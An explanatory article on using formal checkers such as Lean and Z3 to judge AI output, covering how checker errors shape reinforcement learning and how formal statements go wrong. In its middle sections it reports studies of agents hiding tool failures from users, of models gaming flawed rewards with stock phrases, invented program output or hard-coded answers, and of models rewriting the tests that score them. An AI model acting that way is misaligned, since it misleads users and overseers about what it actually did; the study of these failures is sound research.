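| | FormalJudge | LeanPRM | LeanSide |
|---|---|---|---|
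| Formal statement of what to check | A model, or the researchers | Public collections of theorems | A model, for each step of a proof |
| Translation of the output | A model extracts facts | A model writes each step in English and in Lean | Models translate each step into Lean |
| Formal check | Dafny and Z3 combine the facts | Lean checks the training proofs | Lean checks each step |
| Verdict on a new output | Follows from the extracted facts | A learned judge | Lean's result, which a model explains |

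#### FormalJudge

FormalJudge is based on the idea that a language model can answer simple yes-or-no questions more reliably than it can weigh many requirements at once. In the paper's example, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800, with a hotel stay that starts on the day of arrival. The agent books a $450 flight that arrives on 16 March and a $300 hotel stay from 15 March. FormalJudge extracts the dates and prices, turns the requirements into formulas, and has Z3 evaluate them. The total of $750 is within the budget, but the booking fails the check because the hotel stay starts before the traveller arrives.

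The verdict is right, but the formula doesn't match the request. It requires the hotel stay to start on or after the day of arrival, so it would also accept a stay from 20 March. Z3 can't detect this mismatch because the request isn't part of its input.

Zhou, Sheng and colleagues compared FormalJudge with several ordinary judges, all using Claude Opus 4.5, on the actions of seven AI agents. The table shows average accuracy across the agents:

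| Test | What it covers | Plain judge | Judge that writes Python checks | FormalJudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | Safe use of tools | 59.9% | 66.4% | 76.2% |
| VitaBench | Orders and bookings with constraints | 66.2% | 69.8% | 74.8% |
| Deceivers | Hiding failures from the user | 65.4% | 74.7% | 93.7% |

The gain is largest on Deceivers, where FormalJudge had help from the researchers, who wrote its 15 yes-or-no questions and the formulas that combine the answers. The simplest formula marks an agent as deceptive if a tool failed, the agent gave a substantial answer anyway, and it didn't disclose the problem. In one run, an agent could not open a PDF but still wrote a detailed memo about it. The plain judge rated this honest, but FormalJudge flagged it as deceptive.

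But the labels in this test follow nearly the same rule that FormalJudge checks. The researchers broke the agent's tools on purpose and expected a run to be deceptive if the agent then gave a substantial answer without disclosing the failure. FormalJudge therefore received something close to the definition of a right answer, while the plain judge was only asked to say "honest" or "deceptive". The judge that wrote Python also got a hint of the definition but reached only 74.7%, so asking the questions one at a time probably helps too. FormalJudge still scored above 90% when a 7-billion-parameter model answered the questions about runs by agents ten times its size.

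The labels for the other two tests came from frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.5. Those scores measure agreement with learned judges, so they can't show that FormalJudge avoids their errors.

The paper's advantage over Python more likely comes from splitting up the question and fixing the rule that combines the answers than from formal proof. The paper credits proof because it covers every case, not just the particular ones a Python script checks. But once a model has extracted the facts about a run, only one case is left, and an ordinary program could evaluate the formula equally well. Splitting up the question also means the model may have to answer 15 questions where a plain judge answers one.

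Zhou, Sheng and colleagues report that most of the remaining errors come from the language models, which sometimes misread the request or extract a wrong fact. Z3 then combines the facts correctly, but the result can still be wrong. In the VitaBench version, a model also combines the result of the formal check with that of a separate learned check.

#### LeanPRM

LeanPRM uses the formal check to train a learned judge. Claude models write proofs in numbered steps, each with an English sentence and the matching Lean code, without seeing Lean's response. If Lean rejects a step, that step and all later ones count as wrong. A second model classifies each failure as either a mathematical mistake or just badly written Lean, and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues discard the proofs with badly written Lean. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on the English sentences and the labels from 10,634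 proofs. The trained judge takes only English as input, and its verdicts have none of Lean's guarantees.

The trained judge labelled every step correctly in 74.7% of 200 new proofs, up from 48.2% before training. The same model trained instead on PRM800K, a large set of human-labelled steps, reached 60.3%. Four commercial models without this training scored between 71.7% and 80.3%.

These 200 proofs came from the same process as the training data, so tests from other sources are better evidence. On IMO-GradingBench, the judge trained on Lean's labels scored 66.4%, the average of its accuracy on correct proofs and its accuracy on incorrect ones. Guessing would score 50%, the version trained on PRM800K scored 57.0%, and the commercial models scored 80.7–85.4%. When the Lean-trained judge picked one of 16 proofs, it chose a correct one 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random pick.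 On ProcessBench, a set of shorter solutions, it did worse than the version trained on PRM800K.

Lean's acceptances made much better labels than its rejections, as one would expect, because a rejection shows only that a particular piece of code failed. In a blind audit of 99 proofs, Claude Opus 5 disputed only 1 of the 52 labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled wrong. The researchers then removed the kinds of failure that seemed to concern only the Lean code. Yet in each of the two largest kinds that remained, the auditor had judged 13 of 30 rejected steps sound. The auditor is a learned judge and makes mistakes too.

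The benchmark may also contain wrong labels, possibly among the 26 of its 200 proofs that all four commercial models judged differently from the label. A judge trained on labels with the same errors would then score well by repeating them.

The comparison also doesn't show that Lean was necessary. PRM800K contains different problems, and the researchers didn't train a judge on the same proofs with labels from a language model, so they can't tell how much of the gain came from Lean. They also didn't have to write the formal theorem statements, which came from public collections, and audits have found misstated theorems in such collections.

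#### LeanSide

LeanSide is for students who don't know Lean. They write a proof in ordinary mathematical language. Language models then translate it into Lean step by step and try to prove each step, and another model turns Lean's response into feedback. Guo and colleagues tested it in a university linear algebra course, where experts graded 137 proofs from 23 sessions.

LeanSide rarely passed a flawed proof, but it rejected 27% of the fully correct ones, marking 11 of the 56 as containing an error and 4 as incomplete. One reason is that, to answer quickly, the system uses fast models with a library of ready-made results for the expected solutions, so it can fail on a valid but unusual step. Another is that students leave out details a human reader would assume, such as the dimensions of a matrix, and the system fills them in wrongly when it translates the proof.

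Even correct rejections often came with unhelpful explanations. Experts found that only 61 of 97 error messages about individual steps described the real problem. Lean tends to report a failure in a small detail that students wouldn't think of as a separate step.

The most worrying errors happened before Lean checked anything. The models mistranslated 18 of 1,038 correct steps but 22 of 117 wrong ones. In 12 cases, the student had made a small mistake, such as forgetting to transpose a matrix, and the model corrected it in translation because the statement would not have compiled otherwise, so Lean checked a statement the student hadn't written. Guo and colleagues excluded mistranslated steps from their accuracy figures for individual steps, so those figures leave out any approvals caused by these corrections. In another case, the system accepted a wrong step because a model had classified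 it as a known fact, and Lean doesn't check known facts.

Users can catch some of these errors themselves. LeanSide translates each Lean statement back into ordinary language, so students can compare it with what they meant. Students agreed with the experts on whether the translation was faithful for 87% of the faithful steps and 83% of the unfaithful ones.

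## What happens when a model is trained against its checker

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem, a checker scores the attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. When the checker misjudges an attempt, the error therefore affects the model's later attempts too.

### From verdict to reward

Many developers use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model answers the same problem several times, and the checker gives each answer a reward of 1 for acceptance or 0 for rejection. GRPO then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

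advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of rewards in the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If the checker accepts two of eight answers, the average reward is 0.25, so the accepted answers have an advantage of about 1.7 and the rejected ones about −0.6. If the checker accepts all eight or none, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

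The formula doesn't depend on whether an answer is correct. Gupta and Joshi cite an idealised analysis in which GRPO always raises a model's success rate, and they point out that this result holds for any reward of 0 or 1. "Success" here means that the checker accepted the answer. If one of the two accepted answers is wrong, GRPO reinforces it as strongly as the correct one. The next round contains more answers like it, and the checker accepts those too. Training can therefore turn a rare mistake into the model's usual answer, whereas resampling until a fixed judge accepts leaves the model unchanged.

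### Random errors and the factor J

Suppose first that the checker's errors are random: it accepts a share *f* of wrong answers and rejects a share *g* of correct ones, and nothing else about an answer matters. A correct answer then earns 1 − *g* on average and a wrong one earns *f*. With *c* = 1 for a correct answer and *c* = 0 for a wrong one, this is

average reward = *f* + (1 − *f* − *g*) × *c*.

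Every answer gets the first term, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's average. What remains is the true reward signal multiplied by

*J* = 1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate.

Take *f* = 0.2 and *g* = 0.1, so *J* = 0.7, and a group of eight answers of which two are correct. With a perfect checker, the correct answers would be 0.75 above the group's average and the wrong ones 0.25 below it. With this checker, correct answers earn 0.9 on average, wrong ones 0.2, and the group 0.375. The correct answers are now 0.525 above the average and the wrong ones 0.175 below it, which is 70% of the original distance in both cases. (Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of the steps again, so the factor is exact only before that division.)

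If *J* is positive, the model learns in the right direction but more slowly. If *J* is zero, it learns nothing on average, and if *J* is negative, it learns to give wrong answers. By this measure even poor judges look usable. GPT-5.2 Pro accepted 38% of the bad proofs in QEDBench and rejected 9% of the good ones, which gives *J* = 0.53. Llama 4 Maverick's rates give 0.23.

Slower learning still hurts performance when the training budget is fixed, and the two kinds of error do slightly different amounts of harm. Gupta and Joshi describe code-generation experiments by Rad and colleagues in which training with a perfect checker reached a score of 20.8. With *J* = 0.3, the score was 16.0 when the checker mostly made false rejections and 14.6 when it mostly made false acceptances.

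### Experiments with flipped rewards

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model, on 57,000 mathematical problems with known answers. They reversed the rewards for a random share of the problems, so that wrong answers earned 1 and correct ones 0. With no reversals, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 75.9%. With rewards reversed on 40% of the problems, it reached 72.0%. At 50%, where *J* is zero, training failed.

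In a second experiment, Lv and colleagues didn't check the answers at all. They rewarded the model for using stock phrases that often accompany careful reasoning, and its accuracy peaked at 70.2%. Accuracy later fell because the model kept reconsidering its work until it ran out of space for an answer. They conclude that the model already had the knowledge to solve most of these problems, and that training mainly taught it to reason in a way that used this knowledge.

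The tolerance for errors depended on the model. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy dropped to zero when rewards were reversed on 30% of the problems, although *J* was still 0.4 and the formula predicts only slower learning. Tolerance was also lower when the errors came from a learned judge instead of deliberate reversals. On open-ended questions, Qwen-2.5-7B did about equally well with reward models that were 75% and 85% accurate, but clearly worse with one that was 65% accurate.

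MATH-500 is a poor test of whether a Qwen model needs correct rewards. Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on it by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) notes that such gains don't carry over to the Llama and OLMo families and suggests that Qwen had seen the test questions before. Given the first 60% of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the questions, and Llama-3.1-8B for 3.8%. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) argues that memorised questions can't be the whole explanation. It found that models tolerate bad rewards on tasks they are already good at, including some logic tasks on which both a Qwen and a Llama model improved with random rewards. Under either explanation, a model that can improve with bad rewards can make a bad checker look adequate. The rewards did matter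 in Lv and colleagues' set-up, because their run at 50% failed.

Wrong answer keys may also do more harm than random reversals. Earlier work had reported that training on "100% incorrect" answers lowered performance by only 5%. A blog post by the investment firm Bridgewater (2026) describes research by Zhu and Kang, who found that many of those answers were correct. Training on answers that were actually wrong, taken from the model's own mistakes, lowered performance by over 9%.

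In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) ran a more careful version of the experiment on programming. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 small Python tasks with three tests each, and measured the average share of tests its programs passed on 90 other tasks.

| Checker during training | Best score |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.487 |
| The actual tests | 0.900 |
| All results for 10% of groups reversed | 0.891 |
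| All results for 10% of individual programs reversed | 0.864 |
| 10% of individual test results reversed | 0.854 |
| A 30-billion-parameter judge predicting the results | 0.871 |
| A 4-billion-parameter judge predicting the results | 0.704 |

When the researchers reversed whole groups, scores late in training stayed within one point of the error-free runs at error rates up to 20%, and within about two points at 30%. Scores dropped substantially at 40%. These comparisons are imprecise. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from 2.9 points worse than the error-free runs to 1.8 points better.

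If a whole group's rewards are reversed with probability *p*, the model receives the correct advantages with probability 1 − *p* and their opposites with probability *p*, which averages to 1 − 2*p* times the correct ones. This factor equals *J*, since both error rates are *p*. Reversing the rewards of individual programs has the same average effect on each reward, but the scores were about three points lower than with whole-group reversals. One possible reason is that a wrong program can then rank above a correct one within the same group, and the standard deviation also changes, so the advantages no longer average out in the same way. Lv and colleagues had assumed the opposite, that errors on individual answers would only slow training. The evidence against this assumption is weak, because Plesner and colleagues trained only two models for each of these settings.

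The model trained against the 4-billion-parameter judge did far worse than models trained with any of the artificial errors in the table. Its score peaked early and then fell to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave it kept rising. Both judges accepted over 90% of the correct programs, but the smaller one also accepted more wrong programs. Each judge was used in only one training run, and the two runs produced different programs, so the experiment can't isolate the cause.

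Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a task came up, and they state that their results don't cover errors that a checker repeats. Despite their paper's title, they don't claim a general threshold below which errors are harmless.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Real checkers do repeat their errors. Suppose a judge is perfect except that it accepts every answer with some irrelevant feature, which 1% of the model's answers have. Its false acceptance rate is 1% and *J* is 0.99. If the model solves 20% of the problems, an answer without the feature gets an average reward of 0.2, but an answer with it always gets 1. Training therefore makes the feature more common. If every answer ends up with it, the false acceptance rate rises to 100% and *J* falls to zero, even though the original 1% was correct for the model before training.

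In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) produced such errors deliberately. They trained two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B, to add and subtract decimal numbers. Training with an exact checker raised both models' accuracy from about 20% to about 90%. The researchers then added one fault at a time to the checker.

Faults that made the checker reject correct answers only delayed learning, even in an extreme case where it rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to write answers that the language-identification program misclassified. Both models then received useful rewards again.

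Faults that accepted wrong answers did lasting damage. One checker accepted any answer close to the right number. After about 50 training steps it was accepting nearly everything, so the model had almost nothing left to learn from and its accuracy stopped rising. Other checkers accepted any answer that contained a certain word. With one word, which the model simply added to the start of an otherwise normal solution, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% for an exact checker. With another word, the model began writing program code that it could not run and inventing the output. Its accuracy collapsed to 0.6%. (The percentages come from Gupta and Joshi.)

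To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues define the *conditional advantage* of a feature *t*:

*C*(*t*) = average true advantage of the answers that have *t*

The true advantage is the one an exact checker would give. *C*(*t*) is positive if answers with the feature tend to be better than the others in their group, and negative if they tend to be worse. The researchers repeated the experiment with many three-word phrases. Phrases that were common at the start and had a negative *C*(*t*) led to collapse, because the checker was rewarding a habit associated with wrong answers. Common phrases with a positive *C*(*t*) mostly led to a plateau. Rare phrases with a negative *C*(*t*) tended to die out before the model could exploit them.

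Training against a checker with a lower error rate can produce a worse model. Checkers that accepted only near misses that were too high, or only those that were too low, made fewer false acceptances at the start than the checker that accepted both. But the models trained against them ended up less accurate, especially OLMo, probably because the one-sided reward pushed their answers in one direction.

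Occasional exact checks help with some of these faults. An exact check on every tenth training step mostly repaired the plateaus. Preventing collapse required one on every second step, but in most cases the model still learned the feature that fooled the faulty checker and combined it with correct reasoning.

### Learned judges as the source of reward

These faults were artificial, but learned judges have similar ones of their own. Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of checker errors in training and conclude that the damage depends more on whether the model can find and reproduce an error than on how often the error occurs. They describe several runs in which it could:

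- One judge gave high scores to text that looked like the beginning of a solution. After training, 94% of the model's answers consisted of a single stock heading.
- With a judge that returned only yes or no, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly to answers with no content.
- A small model trained on the scores of a process reward model fell from 71% to 31% on school mathematics problems.

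Process reward models score individual steps, so a model can avoid wrong steps by stopping early. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on such scores, and the model learned to write one correct step and leave the problem unsolved. One of these responses, which only split an equation into two cases, scored 0.99. Adding exact answer checks on 10% of the data didn't reliably delay this behavior or improve the final result.

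A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers predicts only roughly how well it will work as a reward. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, judges that were at most 81% accurate made a model worse than before training, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. But according to Egashira and colleagues, *From Accuracy to Robustness* found that model-based checkers, though more accurate than rule-based ones, are easier to exploit in training and can leave the model worse off.

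Developers can retrain a judge on the answers that fooled it. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, this reduced the average number of false acceptances during training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that the original judges had caused. A new search still found inputs that the retrained judges accepted 9–31% of the time.

A second judge may not catch the problem either. In another study, models trained against judges that reason before answering learned to produce text that also fooled the stronger judge used to evaluate them. These models won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark. Without an exact measure of quality, a successful exploit can look the same as a real improvement.

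### A test with an exactly known true reward

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) introduces a task in which a model's explanations can be scored exactly. A short list of rules decides whether an AI agent may use a tool, based on ten features such as the tool, the target and the user's role. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can work out exactly which features account for each decision. A model with 4 billion parameters has to explain the decisions, and the true score measures whether it cites the relevant features and leaves out the others. The researchers trained the model with several flawed rewards and calculated the true score of every explanation during training.

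| What the training reward measured | True score after training (start: 0.731) |
|---|---|
| The true score | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| The true score, with a language model identifying the cited features | 0.865 |
| The true score for an outdated list of rules | 0.875 and 0.840 |
| The true score, with a 5% chance of misreading each feature | 0.821 |
| The same, with a 15% chance | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Whether the explanation names the right decision | 0.714 |
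| Whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision | 0.667 and 0.639 |

(Two figures are two training runs.)

The last reward has no penalty for irrelevant features, so a model can almost always satisfy it by citing nearly every feature. In the first run, this reward reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Late in training, the model cited eight features in a case where three mattered.

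Rewarding explanations only for naming the right decision caused a different problem. Almost all of them named it, so all the answers in a group got the same reward, and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps.

The language-model judge, Claude Haiku, did no measurable harm. Its run ended at 0.865, compared with an average of 0.871 for the true reward. Arunkumar and colleagues had expected trouble because the judge scored explanations too high, but a test on prepared explanations had shown that it put only 9% of pairs in the wrong order. GRPO compares answers within a group, so a judge that scores all of them too high does little damage. The result comes from a single run, though, and the judge only identified which features an explanation cited, while a program decided whether those were the right ones.

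The 15% chance of misreading each feature changes about 80% of explanations when there are ten features. This may explain why Plesner and colleagues found so little harm at similar nominal rates.

Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with other software, a second model and different settings. The reward for citing enough features did harm in all ten new runs, and the harm was clear in seven. But the loss compared with training on the true score was only 0.02 to 0.10, against 0.22 in the original experiment, and they could not explain the difference. They also found that rewards that overrate answers do more damage than rewards that underrate them, after adjusting for how often each misranks answers. That pattern held in the new runs, but its size was too uncertain to estimate.

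### Exact checks of the wrong thing

A model can exploit a checker that applies its test without error if the test is only a proxy for the real goal. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) give models a set of trains, some going east and some going west, and ask for a rule that explains the difference, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". Their checker runs the rule and compares its predictions with the known directions. Some models just list the trains that go east, which predicts every direction correctly without explaining the difference.

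To catch this, Helff and colleagues rename all the trains and cars and check the answer again, a test that a real rule passes and a list of names fails. Of 1,000 tasks, GPT-5 used the shortcut on 4 and the much smaller GPT-5 Nano used it on 368, including 74% of the hardest quarter of tasks. GPT-5 Mini used it more often when it had more time to reason, going from never at the lowest setting to 32 times at the middle one and over 80 times at the highest.

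As far as the researchers know, only models trained with this kind of reinforcement learning used the shortcut. They infer that the training causes it, but the comparison between models is weak evidence, because they had to guess how OpenAI trained its models and two of the three OLMo models with such training never used the shortcut.

Their controlled experiment is more convincing. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model in the same way, one with the original checker and the other with the stricter checker, which used renamed trains. With the original checker, the training score and the score with renamed trains began to separate after about 250 steps. By step 500, the training score was about 3.5 points higher on a 10-point scale. With the stricter checker, the gap stayed close to zero. They did only one run with each checker.

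Unit tests have the same weakness. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small coding models on 250 Python tasks, with rewards based on either the original tests (about three per task) or a much larger set (about 105 per task). Across five runs of each kind with the main model, the original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points. About half of the programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set were wrong. Most of the others failed because of problems with the larger set.

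Yet on new tasks, the models trained with the larger set scored only 0.2 points higher, and the study rules out a difference of more than about 0.75 points with 95% confidence. Wrong programs didn't become more common among the accepted ones during training, and the untrained models already wrote the same wrong programs. Zhang's models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 400 steps, so they may have been too weak, or trained too briefly, to learn to exploit the tests.

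Models do exploit tests when there is an easier way to pass than solving the task. Gupta and Joshi describe set-ups in which the model could change the testing program itself. In one, only two of eight models learned to do this without first seeing examples. In another, a small model ended up changing the program in 99.9% of its attempts and solving 1.2% of the tasks.

### Proof checkers as rewards

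A sound proof checker has a false acceptance rate of zero, so *J* = 1 − *g*. This is never negative, and it is positive as long as the checker accepts some correct answers. Training cannot teach a model to get a false statement past such a checker. The model can learn to avoid false rejections, for example by writing its proofs in a form that Lean handles well, much as Qwen learned to avoid English. The main practical limit is that a model which never finds a proof gets a reward of zero every time and learns nothing.

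This argument assumes that a person has fixed the statement and that it matches what the person meant. The weak specification of sorting requires only that the output be in order, so a program that always returns the empty list passes with a trivial proof. Real sorting programs are harder to write and prove correct, so they earn the reward less often. Training would therefore favour the empty-list program, and the kernel would correctly accept every proof. If the model also writes the specification, it can choose a vacuous one, which is the easiest to satisfy.

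Gupta and Joshi describe *JURY-RL*, a system that comes close to this situation. It trains a model on questions without an answer key. The model answers each question several times, a translation step turns the most common answer into a formal statement, and that answer earns a reward only if Lean accepts a proof of the statement. This worked about as well as training with a real answer key. One model, for example, averaged 35.4 over nine benchmarks, compared with 35.6 when trained with the key. But only 84.5% of the answers that passed the translation and proof steps were correct. Most of the rest probably passed because the formal statement didn't match the question. A model can learn to exploit a repeated mistake in the translation, just as it can with a repeated mistake by a judge.

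Bugs in the checking software also matter more in training. A mathematician who uses Lean honestly is unlikely to run into a bug in the kernel, but a model in training may submit millions of proofs and is rewarded for any that pass. So developers who use Lean to assign rewards have an extra reason to use `comparator`.

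## Where formal checks have failed

Most known failures of formal checks come from statements that don't mean what their authors intended. Others come from bugs in the software that checks proofs, or from parts of a program that no proof covers. None of the cases below came from a contradiction in Lean's logic.

### Wrong statements in benchmarks

Developers use benchmarks, collections of problems written in Lean, to measure how well models prove theorems. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checks on five widely used ones. The checks covered 13 released versions with about 10,000 problems and produced 4,833 findings. In 398 cases, the checks also proved that something was wrong, for example by finding numbers for which a theorem is false.

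Neither number is an error rate. Most of the findings are warnings about expressions that are risky in Lean but may be harmless. Lean gives every arithmetic expression a value, so 2/0 is 0, and 2 − 3 is also 0 in the natural numbers. A theorem that divides by *x* without requiring *x* ≠ 0 may therefore have an odd meaning when *x* = 0. This type accounts for 1,518 of the findings. The audit also counted a problem once for each version that contains it. Of the 398 proven faults, 199 are in a single benchmark, ProverBench, where they are axioms in the problem files. A model can "prove" a statement by citing an axiom that asserts it, even if the statement is a perfect translation.

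Some of the other faults are premises that can never hold, which make any conclusion provable. An earlier version of the benchmark CombiBench had a problem about the smallest period *N* of a repeating sequence. Its Lean version required that no number below *N* be a period, but the definition it used counts 0 as a period of every sequence. Other problems were wrong before translation. One ProverBench problem gives a formula with two variables swapped, so even a perfect translation would be false.

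These faults can move a model's score in either direction. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected by hand 20 problems with proven faults that had made them impossible to solve. One model then solved three of the corrected problems and another solved two, though neither had solved any of the originals. Statements that are too weak raise scores because they are easier to prove. Pass rates on the ProofNet benchmark fell when the researchers used a version with such statements repaired.

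Similar faults occur in research mathematics. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 Lean statements, led by Google DeepMind, including 1,642 open problems. Although experts review every contribution, contributors have had to fix 291 wrong statements, equal to about 4% of the collection's current size. Nobody knows how many remain. *h1* (2026), an audit from October, found more. Problem 507 on the list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős concerns the smallest area of a triangle formed by three points from a set. The Lean version allowed negative areas and let a triangle use the same point twice, which gives an area of zero.

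Formalising a problem sometimes exposes a gap in its original statement. Attempts to formalise Erdős's problem 978 showed that the question needed several unstated conditions, which the English version now includes.

It can be hard to tell afterwards what an AI system solved. Boris Alexeev used Aristotle, an AI prover, to prove problem 124 on the same list. According to *Formal Conjectures*, the Lean statement contained an unintended extra premise, but Aristotle's proof didn't need it. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, Aristotle found a trivial proof of a weaker problem than the one Erdős meant. Both accounts can be right if the English version of the problem was already too weak.

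### How often models mistranslate

People increasingly use models to write the formal statements too, which researchers call *autoformalisation*. Lean can confirm that these statements are well formed, but not that they are *faithful*, i.e. that they mean the same thing as the originals.

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had several systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. One system, an agent built on GPT-5.2 that could search Lean's library and read its error messages, produced 198 well-formed translations. Two learned judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rejected 67 of these as unfaithful. The majority of three human reviewers agreed in 54 cases, so at least 27% of the well-formed translations were wrong.

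One of the wrong translations contains a subtle error. The textbook claims that a non-empty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under multiplication and inverses. The claim assumes that the matrices have inverses. Lean uses the zero matrix as the inverse of any matrix that doesn't have one, so the set that contains only the zero matrix meets all the translation's conditions but doesn't contain the identity. Gemini gave this translation 10 out of 10, and so did one of the three reviewers. The other two gave it 5 and 2.

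Lean's error messages increased the share of well-formed translations that the judges rejected. Without any tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 well-formed translations, and the judges rejected 9 of them (17%). With error messages it produced 203, and the judges rejected 76 (37%). The messages still helped overall, raising the number of accepted translations from 45 to 127. But a model that keeps editing a statement until Lean reports no errors may also change what the statement means.

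Newer models do far better. Without tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced well-formed translations of 94% and 96% of the statements. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, rejected 54 of these translations, but a closer review by two newer models found real translation errors in only 4 of the 54. The true number of errors is probably higher, because nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, and one of the reviewers was Opus 5.5 itself.

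Two other studies used Lean to expose wrong translations. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used problems that have only one right answer. If Lean accepts proofs of two different answers to the same formal statement, the statement must be wrong. One problem was to find how many children share 12 candies if each gets 4. The translation required only that the answer divide 12, so Lean accepted proofs of both 3 and 6.

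| Translator | Material | Share found unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with tools | Textbook statements | 27% of well-formed translations |
| GPT-6 Astra | Textbook statements | 0.5% of well-formed translations |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Textbook statements | 1.4% of well-formed translations |
| Three open-weight translators | Problems with one answer | 6.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Problems with one answer | 1.8% |

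All these figures are lower bounds, and the two kinds of material aren't comparable. The test with two answers works only if a prover finds a second answer, and it misses a wrong translation that has just one provable answer. In the main experiment with open-weight translators, Lean accepted a proof for only 46% of the statements, and 5.4% of all statements failed the test. That is about 12% of the statements with an accepted proof, which is the more relevant share for a user who hears that Lean has accepted an answer. (The answer may still be right, as 3 was for the candies.)

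The other study looked at false inputs. A translator used to check someone's reasoning has to preserve mistakes so that Lean can reject them. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) took 12,784 correct steps from mathematical solutions and had a model alter each one to make it false. Eight systems translated both versions, and a prover tried to prove the translations. If it proved the translation of a false step, the translator had almost certainly changed the meaning.

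All four models trained specifically for translation often silently turned false steps into provable statements. Goedel was the best of them at translating correct steps, but it also did this more often than the other three on the three harder sets of problems. In one example, Kimina, another of the four, changed a variable from a real number to a natural number. No natural number satisfied the premise, so the translated step was vacuously true. Cornish and colleagues suggest that these models learned to produce provable statements because their training favoured correct Lean proofs. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, made false steps provable less often. Guo and colleagues saw the same tendency when LeanSide translated students' proofs. They also found that it sometimes turned vague steps into stronger claims than the student had made.

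Even a faithful statement can leave a loophole if the model has to supply the answer as well as the proof. A model asked to find all real numbers *x* with *x*² = 4 can answer "the set of all *x* with *x*² = 4". Lean accepts this because it is true. Lin and colleagues prevent this by letting their model propose only whole numbers and finite decimals as new answers.

### How people find wrong statements

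A common way to find a wrong statement is to try to prove things that should be false, or disprove things that should be true. More than a third of the entries in the *Formal Conjectures* collection are small test theorems and basic facts about its definitions. Google DeepMind also runs AlphaProof, an AI prover, across the whole collection. When AlphaProof proves or disproves a statement, the usual explanation is that the statement was wrong, so a surprisingly easy proof of a famous problem is a reason to reread the statement.

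Such tests don't catch a statement that is reasonable but different from the one intended. Catching that requires comparing the Lean code with the English text, and researchers often give this job to a learned judge. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on 92 problems, asking about six kinds of error in each. The model found 91% of the known errors, but only 24% of the errors it flagged were real. They recommend using such a judge to decide which statements a person should read first.

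As translators improve, a larger share of a judge's rejections will be wrong, because fewer translations are unfaithful. Suppose a judge rejects 10% of faithful translations and accepts 10% of unfaithful ones. If 30% of translations are unfaithful, 79% of its rejections are correct, but if only 1% are unfaithful, that share falls to 8%. *Beyond Compilation* found something close to this with the two newest models. GPT-5.2 gave nearly identical translations scores of 10 and 2, and Lean proved that nine pairs of translations with conflicting verdicts were equivalent.

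Judges also miss errors that a proof can expose. Lin and colleagues showed two judges, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-6 Astra, 225 statements for which Lean had accepted two answers. Both judges called 17 of them faithful. They changed their verdicts on all 17 after the researchers told them that Lean had accepted two answers and asked why.

A model can repeatedly miss errors in its own work. In *AI4SLT*, Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026) built a Lean library of statistical learning theory with about 30,000 lines of code. People planned the proofs and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote much of the Lean code, over roughly 500 hours of supervised work. Three false statements survived several rounds of the model's own review. One used rectangles to bound the area under a curve, with a method that works only if the curve always rises or always falls, which this one didn't. Another claimed that one of two conditions always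 holds, but for some values neither does.

The paper's account of the three cases suggests that Lean never accepted a false theorem, although the paper describes this failure as the successful proof of a false statement. The model never completed the proofs. It kept leaving gaps marked `sorry` and proposing bigger rewrites until a person found counterexamples, so the failure was in the model's review. The researchers now advise people to review every statement before anyone tries to prove it, and to suspect the statement when a proof keeps failing.

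Human reviewers also make mistakes. In *Beyond Compilation*, pairs of reviewers agreed on only 70–75% of a set of rejected translations. Two translations that a majority of reviewers called faithful were wrong, and another check confirmed the errors using Lean.

### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

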